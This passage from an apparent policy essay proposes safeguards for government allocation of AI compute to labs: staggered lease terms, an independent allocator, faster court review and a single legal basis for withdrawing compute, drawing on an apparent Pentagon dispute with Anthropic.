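*Fixed terms* limit how much compute officials can threaten to withhold at once. With one-year shares, they could threaten all 400,000 of Lab A's units every year, whereas staggered four-year leases would put only about 100,000 up for renewal in any year. A president would still oversee the renewal of every unit within one term. The law could go further and renew each share automatically unless the agency proved a listed violation, but then few units would become available for D. If the government instead auctioned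 expiring leases, labs would have to outbid one another rather than please officials.

*An independent allocator* could be a commission with members from more than one party, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct. This protection is legally uncertain in the United States, because the Supreme Court has since 2020 narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal. A commission needs less independence if it only applies a formula or runs an auction.

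The allocator should be separate from government users of compute. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon was both a customer arguing over contract terms and the agency that declared its supplier a risk. If it also controlled the renewal of compute allowances, it could demand better terms from every lab. American radio spectrum management is a partial model, since the FCC licenses companies while the NTIA manages the government's own frequencies. Defence and intelligence agencies would still have evidence the allocator needed, such as signs that a foreign government had penetrated a lab. They could submit it in writing and let the lab reply, or show it to a judge if it was secret.

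Court review may come too late. Anthropic won in California almost six months after the Pentagon's designation, by which time a one-year compute share would be nearly half over. The June export order interrupted service to Anthropic's customers even though it lasted only 18 days. A compute law could pause only the disputed training during an appeal and let the lab keep running its existing models. An emergency suspension of a whole share could expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

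The law should also be the only legal basis for taking compute away, so that officials who lost under one statute could not try another. Officials could still pressure firms through export controls and government contracts. The June order disabled two of Anthropic's models without taking away any of the company's chips.
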